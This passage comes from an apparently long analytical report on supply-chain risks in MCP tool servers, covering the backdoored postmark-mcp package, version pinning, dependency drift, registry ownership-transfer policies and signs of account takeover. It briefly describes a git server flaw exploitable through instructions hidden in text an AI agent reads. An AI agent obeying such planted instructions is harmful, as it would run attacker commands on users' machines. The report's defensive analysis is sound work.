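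`postmark-mcp` came from a developer with an established GitHub profile and 31 other npm packages. Its first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied the developer on every email an agent sent. The emails still went out normally, and recipients could not see the extra address.

The security company Koi found the line and contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies that users had already installed kept forwarding email. The developer's motive is unknown.

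The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on September 15, 2025, and released version 1.0.16 on September 17, so all the clean versions appeared within about two days. These dates don't support Koi's description of a tool that users had relied on for months. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* can be read as dating Koi's warning to September 17 too. Koi says that its scanner flagged the release immediately, but it published its findings on September 25. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, followed a day later.

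The download figures fit this short period. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, while Koi reports 1,500 a week. Both can be right if the package was online for about ten days, but then downloads ran at that weekly rate for little more than a week. Koi calls its own damage figures a "guestimate".

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1,643 downloads in total | Download count |
| 1,500 downloads a week | Rounded download count, covering little more than one week |
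| 20 percent in active use | Koi's guess |
| 300 organisations | 20 percent of 1,500, treating each download as a separate organisation |
| 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day | 300 organisations, each sending a guessed 10 to 50 emails |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* applies the 20 percent to 15,000 users, which would give 3,000 organisations, not the 300 it reports. The 15,000 is probably an error for 1,500, which would give the reported 300. Even 1,500 likely overstates the number of users, because automated systems also download new packages. Nobody has published a count of people whose email the developer received.

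### Which checks would have stopped postmark-mcp

A client that checked for a change of publisher would have given no warning, because the same npm account published every version. A check at installation that the publisher was Postmark would have caught the package before any user ran it. Postmark says that it had no part in the package and tells users to avoid any tool that claims to come from the company but isn't in its documentation. Semgrep likewise concludes that using the genuine server on GitHub would have kept users safe. The installation check helps only people who wanted Postmark's own server, because a user who knowingly chose an independent developer's version would have installed it anyway.

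The exact-content rule would have protected anyone who approved one of the clean versions, since 1.0.16 would have needed review. The reviewer would have had one new line to read, containing an unfamiliar email address. But the clean versions were the newest for only about two days and the malicious one for up to eight, so many users probably installed 1.0.16 first. A pin would have kept the back door in place for those users, even after the developer deleted the package. This weakens postmark-mcp as evidence for pinning, and the case supports reviewing code before the first approval at least as strongly.

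### A pinned copy of weather-notes after a takeover

Suppose a user's entry runs `weather-notes@1.4.2` instead of `weather-notes@latest`, and a thief then takes over Alice's npm account. The thief can publish 1.4.3 but cannot change the files of 1.4.2, so the user's agent keeps using Alice's last release until somebody decides to install the thief's version. The same happens if Alice sells the package to an honest buyer.

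The thief might try to delete the old version to force an upgrade. A client with a saved copy would keep working, while a new machine would get an error, which is inconvenient but safe.

The delay helps even if the user never reads the new code, because other people may discover a problem first. The malicious LiteLLM release, for example, was on PyPI for less than two hours.

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu et al., 2026) examined public GitHub repositories containing configurations for AI coding agents. Of the 1,063 setups that configured MCP servers, 260 (24.5 percent) started at least one server package without a fixed version. The other setups did not necessarily pin every version, since some may use only remote servers or programs stored in the project. The researchers also looked for repositories that advertise agent tools, so the rate may differ in private use.

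### Packages that change beneath the pin

`weather-notes` depends on packages by other authors for tasks such as making web requests, and those packages depend on others. Pinning `weather-notes` does not automatically pin any of them. The event-stream attacker exploited this gap, and tool servers have the same weakness. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* found that packages attackers compromised in September 2025, including debug and chalk, were indirect dependencies of the official MCP development kit for TypeScript.

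*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that James Lagermann, in the lab of the network security company Corelight, found a server that had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its configuration named one fixed release throughout. Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed version, including those that handled encryption and login tokens.

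The cause was `uvx`, a launcher that does for Python what `npx` does for JavaScript. One server's project supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, but `uvx` ignored it and chose the dependencies again from PyPI whenever it rebuilt its cached copy. One server started 162 times in a week, mostly from a cached copy, but the cache still held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

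At that pace, a dependency that was malicious for two hours would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of entering a given machine's next build, if rebuilds happen at random times. The risk from each attack is small but grows with the number of attacks and machines. On Corelight's workstation, the servers also had access to important systems. In one week they connected over 1,600 times to 11 company management tools, including the firewall.

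Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, following the recommended instructions would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. The sample is small and not random, and Corelight did not report finding malicious code in the changed packages. The tests show that the code can change under a fixed version number, which is enough to break the exact-content rule.

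Corelight also tested a remedy on five servers. It pinned each server to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started the installed program directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and their package lists never changed.

| How the client runs weather-notes | Alice's code | Packages beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| `npx` with the `latest` tag | Can change at any start | Can change |
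| `npx` with version 1.4.2 | Fixed | Can change when `npx` rebuilds its copy |
| Installed once from a lock file and started directly | Fixed | Fixed |
| Remote address | Can change at any request | Can change at any request |

Pinning only direct dependencies can increase exposure to known flaws. In a larger study, *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated a year in which 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects each pinned only the packages they used directly. The average number of dependency links that still accepted automatic updates fell from 432 to 428, while the average number of packages with known flaws rose from 2.1 to 2.7.

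In projects with 498 or more dependencies, pinning increased the number of links open to updates. Strict pins make it more common for two packages to require different versions of a third. npm then installs both versions, and each may bring further dependencies.

The result applies less to a server like the one with 69 packages, because pinning did reduce exposure in small projects. The reversal is also specific to npm, and the simulation assumed that nobody updated a pin all year. He and his colleagues recommend a lock file for the whole set of dependencies, which is similar to Corelight's remedy. But when somebody else installs Alice's package, npm ignores the ordinary lock file in her project, so each user, or the user's client, would have to create one.

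Even a server whose code is frozen can fetch new instructions while it runs. If version 1.4.2 downloads a script from Alice's domain each time it starts, whoever buys the domain can change what the server does without touching the approved files. A reviewer would have to reject code that does this.

### Security fixes that a pin keeps out

A pinned server also misses security fixes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two flaws in `mcp-server-git`, Anthropic's official server for working with code repositories. The first allowed harmful commands to run on the user's machine, and an attacker could exploit it by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. The second let the server reach files outside the repository it was supposed to stay in. Version 2025.12.17 fixed both flaws, but a server pinned to an earlier release still has them.

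Users of old versions may get little warning. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 85.2 percent of applications keep their list of tool servers in a file, but the most common filename, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7 percent of those, so a security scanner can't rely on one filename to find the servers. No vulnerability database is dedicated to MCP servers, though general databases record some cases, including postmark-mcp and the Git flaws.

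*AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports four serious flaws in reference servers that their maintainers archived in May 2025. The worst flaw, in the Puppeteer server for controlling a browser, lets an attacker run any command on the machine. The maintainers declined to fix it because they no longer support the code. npm has counted more than 17.3 million downloads of these and other deprecated servers since July 2025. The researchers had seen no attacks using the flaws.

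The exact-content rule would never trigger a review of the Puppeteer server's approval, because the server's code doesn't change. But what people know about the code has changed, so an approval would also need to lapse when somebody reports a serious flaw, or after a fixed period.

A change of control makes this harder. If Alice leaves a flaw in `weather-notes` 1.4.2 and Bob fixes it after taking over, her users must either accept code from a publisher they don't know or keep running code with a flaw that attackers can read about. They can limit the risk by comparing the two versions, which is practical if Bob changed ten lines but much less so if he rewrote the program.

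Freezing every dependency adds more of this work. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched that day. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for flaws every night and updates them the next morning. Few individual users will do that, and those who approve updates without reading them lose most of the protection. An organisation can review a release once for all its staff.

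### What a client can fix for a remote server

A client never receives a remote server's program, so it cannot hash the code. It can save the server's address and a hash of the tool definitions, and refuse to continue if either changes. This would catch a new tool or a rewritten description but, as with ETDI, not a change in the program itself.

Pinning a remote server's address approves the server only by name. It also doesn't stop somebody who buys weather-notes.example after Alice lets the domain lapse, because the address stays the same. If Alice's server was open to anyone, the buyer could have saved its tool definitions beforehand and can now return identical ones. Every value the client saved then still matches, so the client sends the user's requests and credentials to a stranger.

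Tying approval to a fixed address can also raise a false alarm when an honest publisher moves its server. Kraishan found that 370 of 8,900 servers with more than one version in the MCP Registry had moved their endpoint to a different host while keeping the same registered name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but there is no way to distinguish them from takeovers using the registry data. Kraishan recommends that clients save the host at first use and tell the user if it changes.

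When a publisher moves a server to a new host, a client that keeps its own copy of the address continues to call the old host, which the publisher may no longer be paying for. If the old host was on the publisher's own domain and the domain lapses, whoever buys it receives requests from users who never updated their entries. Publishers who move therefore need to keep the old domain for as long as clients may still use it.

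A signing key doesn't pass to the buyer with the domain, so the client can use it to check the server's identity. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that a server publish a signed statement at a standard location beside its endpoint, and that the client check the signature against keys it already trusts. The client also keeps a list of permitted tools and refuses any other before sending a request. A buyer without Alice's key could not sign a new statement but might copy her old one, so the client also needs a short expiry date or a fresh signature at each connection. Because the key identifies Alice rather than her code, this is still the identity rule, and the check still passes if she changes the program.

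Tying approval to the exact code on a remote server would require remote attestation. *TrustMee* (2026) describes the general method, in which a machine sends a verifier evidence of the software it is running. The evidence can come from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operator. The client could compare the reported hash of the code with the one its user approved and withhold credentials if they differ, as they would if someone bought the server's domain and ran other code.

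This would protect users of remote servers almost as well as a frozen local copy does, but only if Alice runs the service on suitable hardware. Someone would also have to review the program behind the approved hash, and Alice may not want to publish that program. When she installs an update, it replaces the old program at the endpoint, so users who have not approved the new one lose the service unless she runs both.

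## The case for making registries and organisations responsible

The identity and exact-content rules both leave the decision to the user. When a client reports that `weather-notes` has a new publisher or new code, the user has to find out who Bob is or read the changes, and most users can do neither. The third view is that whoever lists or permits a server should do this work. A registry, a client maker or an employer would watch who controls the server, block doubtful transfers, and withdraw the server for everyone if it became malicious.

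These organisations have information that users lack. For example, PyPI's logs recorded the password reset that let an attacker take over the ctx package. These organisations can also act for many users at once, as Google did when it disabled installed copies of The Great Suspender.

An organisation can also require owners to disclose facts that no software can detect. When Ramen bought Coplay, the GitHub account behind Unity MCP stayed the same. A directory could have required Coplay to report the sale, and removed the server if it didn't.

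### How registries decide who gets a name

PyPI has the most formal process for unmaintained packages. Under PyPI's *Name Retention*, which sets out a policy known as PEP 541, a project counts as abandoned only if it meets three tests:

- PyPI's administrators cannot reach the owner.
- The project has had no release in the past twelve months.
- The owner has shown no activity on the project's home page, or the project lists no home page.

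The administrators try to contact the owner at least three times and stop trying after six weeks. They use the email addresses in the owner's profile and the package's author field, and any they find in the package's documentation or on its home page.

Someone who wants to take over an abandoned project on PyPI must show that they tried to reach the owner, that they have improved their own copy, and that releasing it under another name would not be acceptable. PyPI's administrators can still refuse if they have reservations. PyPI promises not to reassign a name against the wishes of an owner it can reach, although a trademark or copyright claim can override those wishes.

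PyPI (2025) handled more than 500 requests under this policy in 2025. It cleared a nine-month backlog and now takes a first look at new requests within a week on average. PyPI does not report how many it granted.

The three tests establish that the owner has gone, but not that the newcomer is honest. An attacker with a plausible improved copy might have obtained the ctx package by applying for it. But buying the author's lapsed domain was easier, because applicants have to make their case in a public issue and wait weeks.

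npm once ran a similar process, which took four weeks. Hackaday's *The Dark Side of Package Repositories* (2021) describes how it went wrong. Andrew Sampson wanted the package name bebop, saw that the existing package had not changed for a long time, and emailed its author with a copy to npm support, as npm's instructions required. Four weeks later, npm gave Sampson the package.

Zach Kelling was still developing bebop, and at least 30 other npm packages depended on it. Kelling never received the email because the address that npm's command gave for the owner had no connection to the package. npm did not return the name. It offered Kelling a GitHub Pro subscription and a $100 voucher for GitHub's shop, and Sampson ended up compensating Kelling.

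npm suspended the process in February 2021, according to Nesbitt. npm's *Dispute Resolution* now excludes requests based on inactivity. npm may also refuse a valid claim to a name if the transfer would endanger people who depend on the package.

crates.io ended its process in 2024 because of the workload. Its team used to contact unresponsive owners on behalf of people who wanted their packages. Rust's *remove_crate_transfer_mediation_policy* (2024), the proposal to stop, explains that requests grew with the registry, took time and usually failed. Anyone who gets no reply from an owner must now choose another name. The team also rejected a request button on the website, because a crowd could use it to harass an owner, and a separate committee, because the same workload would eventually exhaust its members.

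GitHub's *Personal repository access and collaboration* explains that account holders can name a successor to manage their public repositories after they die. The successor must present a death certificate and wait 7 days, or present an obituary and wait 21 days. The successor can then archive the repositories or transfer them to another account, but cannot log in as the dead owner. Nesbitt points out that no package registry has an equivalent procedure, so Alice's successor would receive her repository but not her npm account.

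GitLab, a rival code-hosting service, gives a successor permanent full access to the account, according to its *Designate an account succession beneficiary*. A client that compared account numbers would therefore detect a transfer to a successor on GitHub but not on GitLab.

| Service | If the owner agrees to a transfer | If nobody can reach the owner |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | The two parties arrange it | Administrators may transfer the name after the three tests and a review |
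| npm | The owner transfers the package | npm does not transfer it for inactivity |
| crates.io | The owner adds the new owner | The newcomer must choose another name |
| GitHub repository | The owner transfers it | A named successor can take it after proof of death |

None of these services normally reviews a transfer between willing parties, though event-stream and Unity MCP both changed hands that way. A developer who had completed such a transfer on PyPI noted in *PEP 541 and friendly PyPI transfers* that PyPI's policy barely covers them.

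npm did once object to a sale. According to npm's *The security risks of changing package owners*, the maintainer of koa-router, a web development package, offered it for sale. npm's support team warned that this broke the terms of service, but the package went to a new maintainer anyway. At the time of writing, npm knew of no malicious code in it.

npm also has a technical limit that works better than its rule against sales. Some package names begin with the account name, as in `@alice/weather-notes`. npm's *Transferring a package from a user account to another user account* explains that an owner cannot transfer such a package, so Bob would need to publish a new one under his own name. Unless Alice let him publish under hers, her users would have to change their entries before they ran his code.

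### Names without a maintainer

A registry that refuses all transfers of abandoned names cannot repeat the bebop mistake. But if a maintainer disappears, the name may stay forever with someone who will never publish again. Nesbitt reports in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* that a good share of the open-source packages that other software depends on most already have no active maintainer.

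If a volunteer continues the code under another name, the original keeps its download count and stays in users' configuration files. A participant in *Child Thread* argues that crates.io's refusal to mediate will cause breakage that a transfer would have avoided.

Some registries offer alternatives to a full transfer. The administrators of Hackage, the Haskell registry, can either give a volunteer maintenance rights or upload the volunteer's repaired version themselves. Uploading it themselves fixes the flaw without giving a stranger lasting control, but they have to judge the repair. On Packagist, an owner who leaves can name a replacement package, which the installation program then recommends at every install, though the user still has to decide whether to switch.

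Refusing transfers probably does less damage to tool servers than to ordinary packages. Hundreds of other packages may depend on a library, and each has to change before its users can stop relying on the old code. But someone who uses a tool server such as `weather-notes` directly can switch to a replacement by editing one entry. Telling them about the replacement is harder, because few people would see a warning that `npx` printed while the client was starting a server in the background.

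### What the MCP Registry removes

Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* lists four grounds for removing a server from the MCP Registry: illegal content, malware, spam and failure to work. It does not list a change of owner. The registry also keeps low-quality servers and those with security flaws, so the unfixed flaw in the archived Puppeteer server would not get it removed. The registry warns users to expect "minimal-to-no moderation".

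The registry relies on npm, PyPI and other package registries to scan code, and on the catalogues that copy its records to add further checks. At the registry's launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) invited the public to report malicious servers and impostors. The MCP Registry asks people to complain to the package registry first and then open an issue on GitHub. A remote server may have no package, which leaves only the second of these routes.

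The group that runs the Model Context Protocol registry is too small to investigate the buyer of every server. The protocol's charter of April 2026 lists four active members of the group and one half-hour meeting a week. The group is responsible for namespace ownership and moderation tools, but not for choosing between servers on users' behalf.

When the maintainers remove a server, they set its status to "deleted". The record normally remains readable through the registry's API, but they can erase it in extreme cases, such as when the description itself is illegal.

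Publishers can now set the status too (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They can mark one version or a whole server as deprecated or deleted and add a message of up to 500 characters. Deleted servers no longer appear in ordinary listings, but a catalogue that requests only recent changes still receives them, so it can detect the removal.

The developers decided against a separate field for a replacement server, partly to avoid complications over "trust transfer". Alice can recommend Bob's server in her message, but the registry has no standard field that software can follow automatically.

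Anyone with permission to publish under a namespace can also change the status of its servers. A thief who took over `io.github.alice` could mark Alice's versions as deprecated and recommend a malicious replacement in the accompanying message. The change that gave publishers this power also lets them reverse any status, and its description mentions no exception for servers that the registry's maintainers deleted.

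### Whether the mark reaches installed servers

The "deleted" mark does not normally reach a client that already has the server. Catalogues are meant to read the registry's records, perhaps once an hour, but clients are not meant to read them directly. Model Context Protocol recommends that catalogues keep each server's status up to date, but lets them decide whether to drop deleted servers.

Dropping `weather-notes` from a catalogue, even immediately, affects only people who are looking for a server. An existing user's entry has no link to the registry's record, so the client has nothing to look up and starts the server as usual.

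| Action against weather-notes | Effect on new users | Effect on existing users |
|---|---|---|
| The MCP Registry marks it as deleted | They no longer find it in ordinary listings | None |
| npm removes a malicious version | They cannot download that version | Installed and cached copies keep working |
| The hosting company shuts down the remote version | They cannot connect | They lose the service at the next request |
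| The client maker disables it in the client | They cannot start it | They cannot start it after the client receives the block |

A client could close this gap by saving the server's registry name at installation and checking the server's status before each start. It would also need a rule for when the registry is unreachable. If it started the server anyway, an attacker who could block the check could keep a deleted server running.

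### Anthropic's connector directory

Client makers are better placed to enforce a removal, because they control the software that connects to the server. Anthropic runs a directory of remote servers, which it calls connectors, for all its Claude products.

Anthropic's directory policy requires developers to verify that they own or control every endpoint and domain their server connects to, and to provide verified contact details. The directory terms also require them to keep the necessary rights to the server and to keep their information accurate and up to date. These rules would arguably require a developer who sells a server to report the new company name.

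But neither the policy nor the terms has a clause on sales or transfers, and neither requires the seller to notify users or the buyer to pass a new review. Anthropic carries out ongoing reviews and may remove a server at any time for any reason, though it accepts no duty to monitor servers. The terms do not specify what happens to existing connections after a removal.

Anthropic gets a starting record of the publisher from the submission form, where it asks for a company name, a website, a main contact and whether the company owns the service behind the server. It then scans the submission automatically and by default lists the server as a "Community" connector. A person reviews some submissions. A listing can also get a "Verified" label, but Anthropic warns that verification is not a security audit.

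Unlike the MCP Registry, the directory does not require technical proof that a publisher controls a domain. If Alice sold her company together with weather-notes.example, the address, the tools and the listing could all stay the same. Anthropic would learn of the sale only if somebody reported it or a later review uncovered it.

When a publisher changes the address in a listing, people who connected earlier keep using the old address. Claude then shows their connector as a custom one, and to switch to the new address they have to remove the connector and add it again. This protects existing users if a thief edits the listing, but it can also leave them connected to a domain that the publisher has abandoned and a stranger may later buy.

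### Company allowlists and private registries

An employer can restrict its staff to an allowlist of approved servers, so that one careful review can serve the whole company. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator adds a connector for the organisation before members connect to it with their own accounts. Team plan members who can't add connectors can ask the administrator to add one.

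A company can also run its own private registry and include internal servers, which the official registry does not accept. Model Context Protocol's *Introducing the MCP Registry* expects companies with strict security needs to build private registries on the official data. The protocol's developers publish a standard interface so that clients can read private and public registries the same way.

The standard record contains little about the publisher. SafeDep's record, for example, has no legal owner, contact person or permanent account number. A reader can identify the publisher mainly from the first part of the server's name. An allowlist made up only of package names or addresses contains even less about the publisher, and `weather-notes` would still match it after a sale.

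A company can fill this gap by recording the publisher's account number, the owner at the time of the review and the date of the next check. If it pays for a server, it can also use the contract to require the supplier to report any change of ownership. A volunteer like Alice has no reason to sign such a contract for free software, so the company itself would have to monitor her project.

The tools for managing these lists can disappear too. Google Cloud announced on April 30, in its *Cloud API Registry release notes* (2026), that on July 30 customers would lose the ability to list, enable and disable MCP servers through that service, which gave companies that relied on it three months to find a replacement.

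### The cost of watching owners

The experience of npm and crates.io suggests that this work is expensive. In *[Pre-RFC]: Packages as Namespaces*, a crates.io team member who had worked at npm for three years said npm had a large team of paid support engineers who handled disputes by hand and spent more time on them than on anything else. crates.io had no such staff, and several appeals for volunteers had recruited nobody.

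In 2024, the Rust proposal cited PyPI's inability to keep up with requests as a reason to stop mediating. PyPI appointed its first support specialist and had cleared its backlog by the end of 2025. PyPI (2026) reports that it also resolved 2,221 account-recovery cases that year. Paid staff therefore seem able to manage disputes of this kind, which partly answers the Rust proposal's objection.

But PyPI handled only the 500 or so requests that people brought to it. Users created more than 130,000 new projects in the same year, and owners can transfer projects without asking PyPI. Reviewing all those transfers would take far more work. A registry could review only transfers of widely used servers and rely on automatic checks for the rest, such as PyPI's checks for expired email domains, but this would give users of small servers less protection.

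### Power over small developers

A registry that can block or reassign a server can also misuse that power. In 2016, npm gave the package name kik to the company behind the messaging app Kik, against the wishes of the developer who held it. The developer withdrew his other packages in protest, including left-pad, a few lines of code that many large projects depended on. Those projects failed to install for about two and a half hours, until npm restored left-pad from a backup. npm defended its decision by arguing that people who typed `kik` would expect something related to an app with over 200 million users, which is reasoning that favours whichever party is better known.

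Central removal can create an opening for a takeover. In January 2018, npm wrongly removed a user and blocked 102 packages, according to its *Incident report*. When npm deletes a package at its owner's request, it leaves a placeholder so that nobody else can publish under the name. It had no policy of doing so in this case, so strangers could publish under the blocked names.

Supporters of central control can reply that a registry should be quick to suspend a server but slow to give away its name. It can lift a mistaken suspension within hours, whereas Kelling never got the name bebop back from npm. Developers also need a way to object. The MCP Registry accepts appeals as GitHub issues, but Anthropic's terms give developers no right to stay in its directory.

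The directory does limit some advantages of large companies. Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ* rules out listing fees, negotiated agreements and faster reviews for favoured firms, although a developer needs a paid Claude plan to submit a server. Users can also add remote servers that the directory doesn't list. This gives excluded developers another way to reach users, but it also lets users bypass the directory's checks.

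### How quickly a registry can act

Registries often act too late for the first victims. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66 percent of them within 4 hours and 92 percent within 24. The slowest took four days. These times are good for a service of PyPI's size, but they exclude the time before somebody notices the malware, which was most of the delay in the ctx case.

Removing a malicious package protects everyone who would have installed it later, including users who would never have read a warning. Even a fast removal can come too late for some users, as it did for those who installed the malicious LiteLLM release.

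A registry could act earlier by delaying the first release after a change of owner. If npm held Bob's first version of `weather-notes` for a week and notified the package's users, they would have time to object or pin Alice's last version. The delay would also hold up urgent security fixes, so npm would need staff who could approve those sooner. The delay would apply only if npm knew that the owner had changed, so a buyer who received Alice's password could publish immediately.

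## What outsiders can see when control changes

Clients and users need to know about a change of control as much as registries do. A client can request a new approval only if it detects the new publisher, and a user who pins exact code has more reason to read the next version closely if a stranger wrote it. But the parties to a transfer may not announce it, and a thief won't, so outsiders have to rely on public traces such as maintainer lists, domain records and how a release was built.

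### Warning signs before the node-ipc attack

On May 14, 2026, somebody published three malicious versions of node-ipc, an npm package that lets programs exchange messages. All three came from a maintainer's account, `atiertant`. Carta (2026), in *node-ipc Compromised*, points out several oddities. The account had published nothing for 1,476 days and had never released a version of node-ipc. Its email address used the domain of a software company that no longer seems to exist. The malicious versions had no matching code on GitHub, where the project had last changed in August 2024.

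The email domain had expired in January 2025, and somebody registered it again in 2026. Carta's best guess is that the new holder used it to reset the npm password, but no outsider has seen evidence of the reset. Snyk treats the domain only as a lead. Carta dates the new registration to March 10, while The Hacker News (2026) reports May 7, a week before the attack.

npm has a defence against this method. According to npm's *Threats and Mitigations*, it periodically looks for accounts whose email domains have expired and blocks their password resets. This domain had been expired for over a year, so if the attacker did use a reset, npm's check either missed the account or had stopped blocking it. For accounts without a second factor, npm also emails a one-time code at login, but whoever holds the domain receives that too.

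On April 29, 15 days before the attack, Depi, a monitoring product from Carta's company, flagged the account because of its email domain. Carta does not report how many other accounts Depi flagged that were not later attacked, so it is hard to judge how much attention one such warning deserves. Outside monitoring of this kind is prone to false alarms. npm publishes the email address a maintainer had at each release and does not update it later, so a maintainer who changed addresses years ago can still look exposed.

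### Changes in who publishes

npm and PyPI show who maintains a package, so anyone who had saved the list for `weather-notes` could notice when Bob's name appeared on it. This would reveal a gift like event-stream. It would not have helped with node-ipc, because `atiertant` was already among the twelve maintainers on the list, as Socket's *Popular node-ipc npm Package Infected with Credential Stealer* (2026) notes.

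After the event-stream attack, npm considered requiring a new major version number whenever a package changed owners. Many projects accept small updates automatically but not new major versions, so their developers would have had to opt in to the new owner's code. But npm found it unclear what counts as a transfer, since a strict definition would include every added helper, and noted that an urgent security fix from a new maintainer would look like a disruptive change. The rule would also do little for tool servers, because an entry with the `latest` tag accepts new major versions automatically.

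The name of the person who released a version is more informative than the list. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service, tells a developer when a version comes from someone who has not released the package since the version the developer uses. Such a notice would have flagged `atiertant`, but honest projects trigger it too. One notice names "GitHub Actions" as the new releaser of uuid, a package that generates unique identifiers, apparently because the project had begun to publish automatically. Another names a company's release bot. Socket's *New author*, which documents a similar alert for npm packages, rates its severity as low and calls new collaborators "usually benign".

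The alert also becomes less useful once a project automates publishing through GitHub Actions, because anyone who can start the workflow then publishes under that name. The thief in the GHAPPIER attack used the project's own workflow, so they would not have appeared as a new publisher.

Anyone can easily spot a release that follows a long gap. node-ipc had gone 21 months without a release, and ctx more than seven years. But a maintainer may also return after years to fix a serious flaw, which is when users most need the update. Attackers can avoid this sign by choosing an active project, and most tool servers are too new to have had a long gap between releases.

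### Changes in how a release is built

Some tools check for a missing provenance attestation, which can be a sign of a stolen token. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, can refuse a version whose publishing evidence is weaker than that of earlier releases, according to pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. A tool in the Ecosyste.ms project catalogue fails a build in the same situation.

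A missing attestation can have several innocent explanations. *Trust policy downgrades*, part of the documentation for another installer, aube, mentions maintainers who publish a fix by hand, old version lines with different automation, and mirrors that omit the data. By default, aube exempts 12 packages from the check because their legitimate releases failed it. These include semver and vite, two of the most widely used JavaScript packages, so aube's default settings would not flag a release published with a stolen token for either one.

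Adventures in Nodeland, a JavaScript newsletter, argues that provenance makes matters worse when a thief can publish with it, because it makes a malicious package look more credible.

A new signing key would be stronger evidence of a change in control if tool servers commonly used signing keys, but Kraishan describes signing as largely absent from the MCP ecosystem. Only a client that had saved the old key would notice the new one.

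### Changes in where the code and server are

When someone deletes a GitHub repository and recreates it under the same name, the repository gets a new ID number. Outsiders can detect the change only if they saved the old number, which the MCP Registry no longer requires publishers to supply. A new number also doesn't necessarily mean a new owner, since the original owner might have recreated the repository to remove a password from its history.

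If weather-notes.example lapses and a stranger registers it, the public registration record gets a new creation date. The stranger can't prevent this, so the date is one of the better signs that control has changed. But if someone buys the domain from Alice before it expires, the original date stays. The domain's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its website and mail, often change after a sale, but they also change when Alice switches providers. Registration records usually hide the holder's name, so outsiders can rarely check whether the same person still holds the domain.

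The new operator of an endpoint normally needs a new certificate, and certificate authorities record nearly all certificates in public logs. However, endpoints that haven't changed hands also get new certificates every few months, so the logs are more useful for dating a suspected change than for discovering one.

| Sign | Who can see it | What it can reveal | Innocent cause | How an attacker avoids it |
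|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed maintainer list | Anyone who saved the old list | Gifts, adoptions and sales to a buyer with a separate account | A new colleague | Use an existing maintainer's account |
| First release by a newcomer | Anyone who compares releases | The same transfers, and theft of a little-used account | A new colleague or a move to automated publishing | Use the account or workflow that normally publishes |
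| Release after long silence | Anyone | Takeover or adoption of an abandoned project | The maintainer returns to fix a flaw | Choose an active project |
| Lost provenance | Anyone who compares releases | Stolen passwords and tokens | A release by hand, or a mirror that omits data | Publish through the project's own workflow |
| New signing key | Clients that saved the old key | Transfers and thefts in which the old owner keeps the key | A lost laptop | Steal or buy the key |
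| New repository number under an old name | Anyone who saved the old number | Reclaimed GitHub names | The author recreates the repository | Take over the existing repository |
| New domain registration or name servers | Anyone who saved the old records | Lapsed domains and some sales | A late renewal or a new provider | Buy the domain before it expires and keep its settings |
| New certificate | Anyone, through public logs | A new operator at the same address | Routine renewal | Nothing needed, because it looks like a renewal |
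| Moved endpoint | Anyone who compares registry versions | Sales, and stolen or reclaimed namespaces | A new hosting company | Keep the address and replace the program behind it |

### Moved endpoints in the MCP Registry

The only count covering the whole MCP Registry is of moved endpoints. Kraishan's count uses the registry's August 2026 records for 21,643 servers, which had 72,606 versions in total. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version to compare, 370 (4.2 percent) had moved to a different host under the same name. Some moved more than once, for a total of 441 moves.

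The share would be higher among servers that have a remote endpoint, because many of the 8,900 run only on the user's machine. About 36 percent of all version records list an endpoint. If the same proportion holds for the 8,900 servers, roughly one in nine remote servers had moved.

Suppose that version 1.4.2 of `weather-notes` lists mcp.weather-notes.example and version 1.5.0 lists an address at a hosting company. Alice may have moved the server to save money, Bob may have taken over the project and put the server on his own account, or a thief with Alice's GitHub token may have published the new version. In each case, the registry stores the old name, a new version number, a new address and a date. It does not publish the permanent number of the account that logged in, so readers cannot tell the three cases apart.

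Kraishan considers most of the moves routine, which is reasonable, but the study did not test this. It used published records and did not connect to any server. There were only 441 moves in about eleven months, fewer than two a day, so someone could investigate them. The registry could write to each publisher, but a thief who had taken the publisher's email as well as the namespace could reply. A better check is to look for a notice of the move on the old endpoint, because a thief who held only the namespace could not put one there. This check fails if the old host has already shut down.

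There could also be more than 370 takeovers. If a stranger buys weather-notes.example, Kraishan's comparison finds no move because the host keeps its name. It would also miss a new owner who replaced the program without changing the address, and the registry keeps no history of tool definitions that might reveal the replacement.

The study covers only the official registry, on one date, and describes what publishers declared there. A few servers publish far more often than the rest, one of them 1,159 times, but limiting each server to 20 comparisons changed the 4.2 percent figure by less than 0.05 percentage points. Kraishan also scanned source code for weaknesses, and only 56 percent of the findings in a manually checked sample were correct, but the endpoint count does not depend on that scanner.

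Kraishan found that servers whose descriptions or destinations changed while their identifiers stayed the same had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. As Kraishan suggests, careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the weaknesses, so the link is not evidence that hostile owners made the changes.

### How often registry descriptions change

People will notice warnings about changed records only if they are fairly rare. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how often the official registry's records change, using 120 snapshots taken from April 30 to July 28, 2026, as the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. Of the 18,748 servers that appeared in enough snapshots to analyse, 75.2 percent never changed in any field, and the 5 percent that changed most accounted for 61 percent of the changes.

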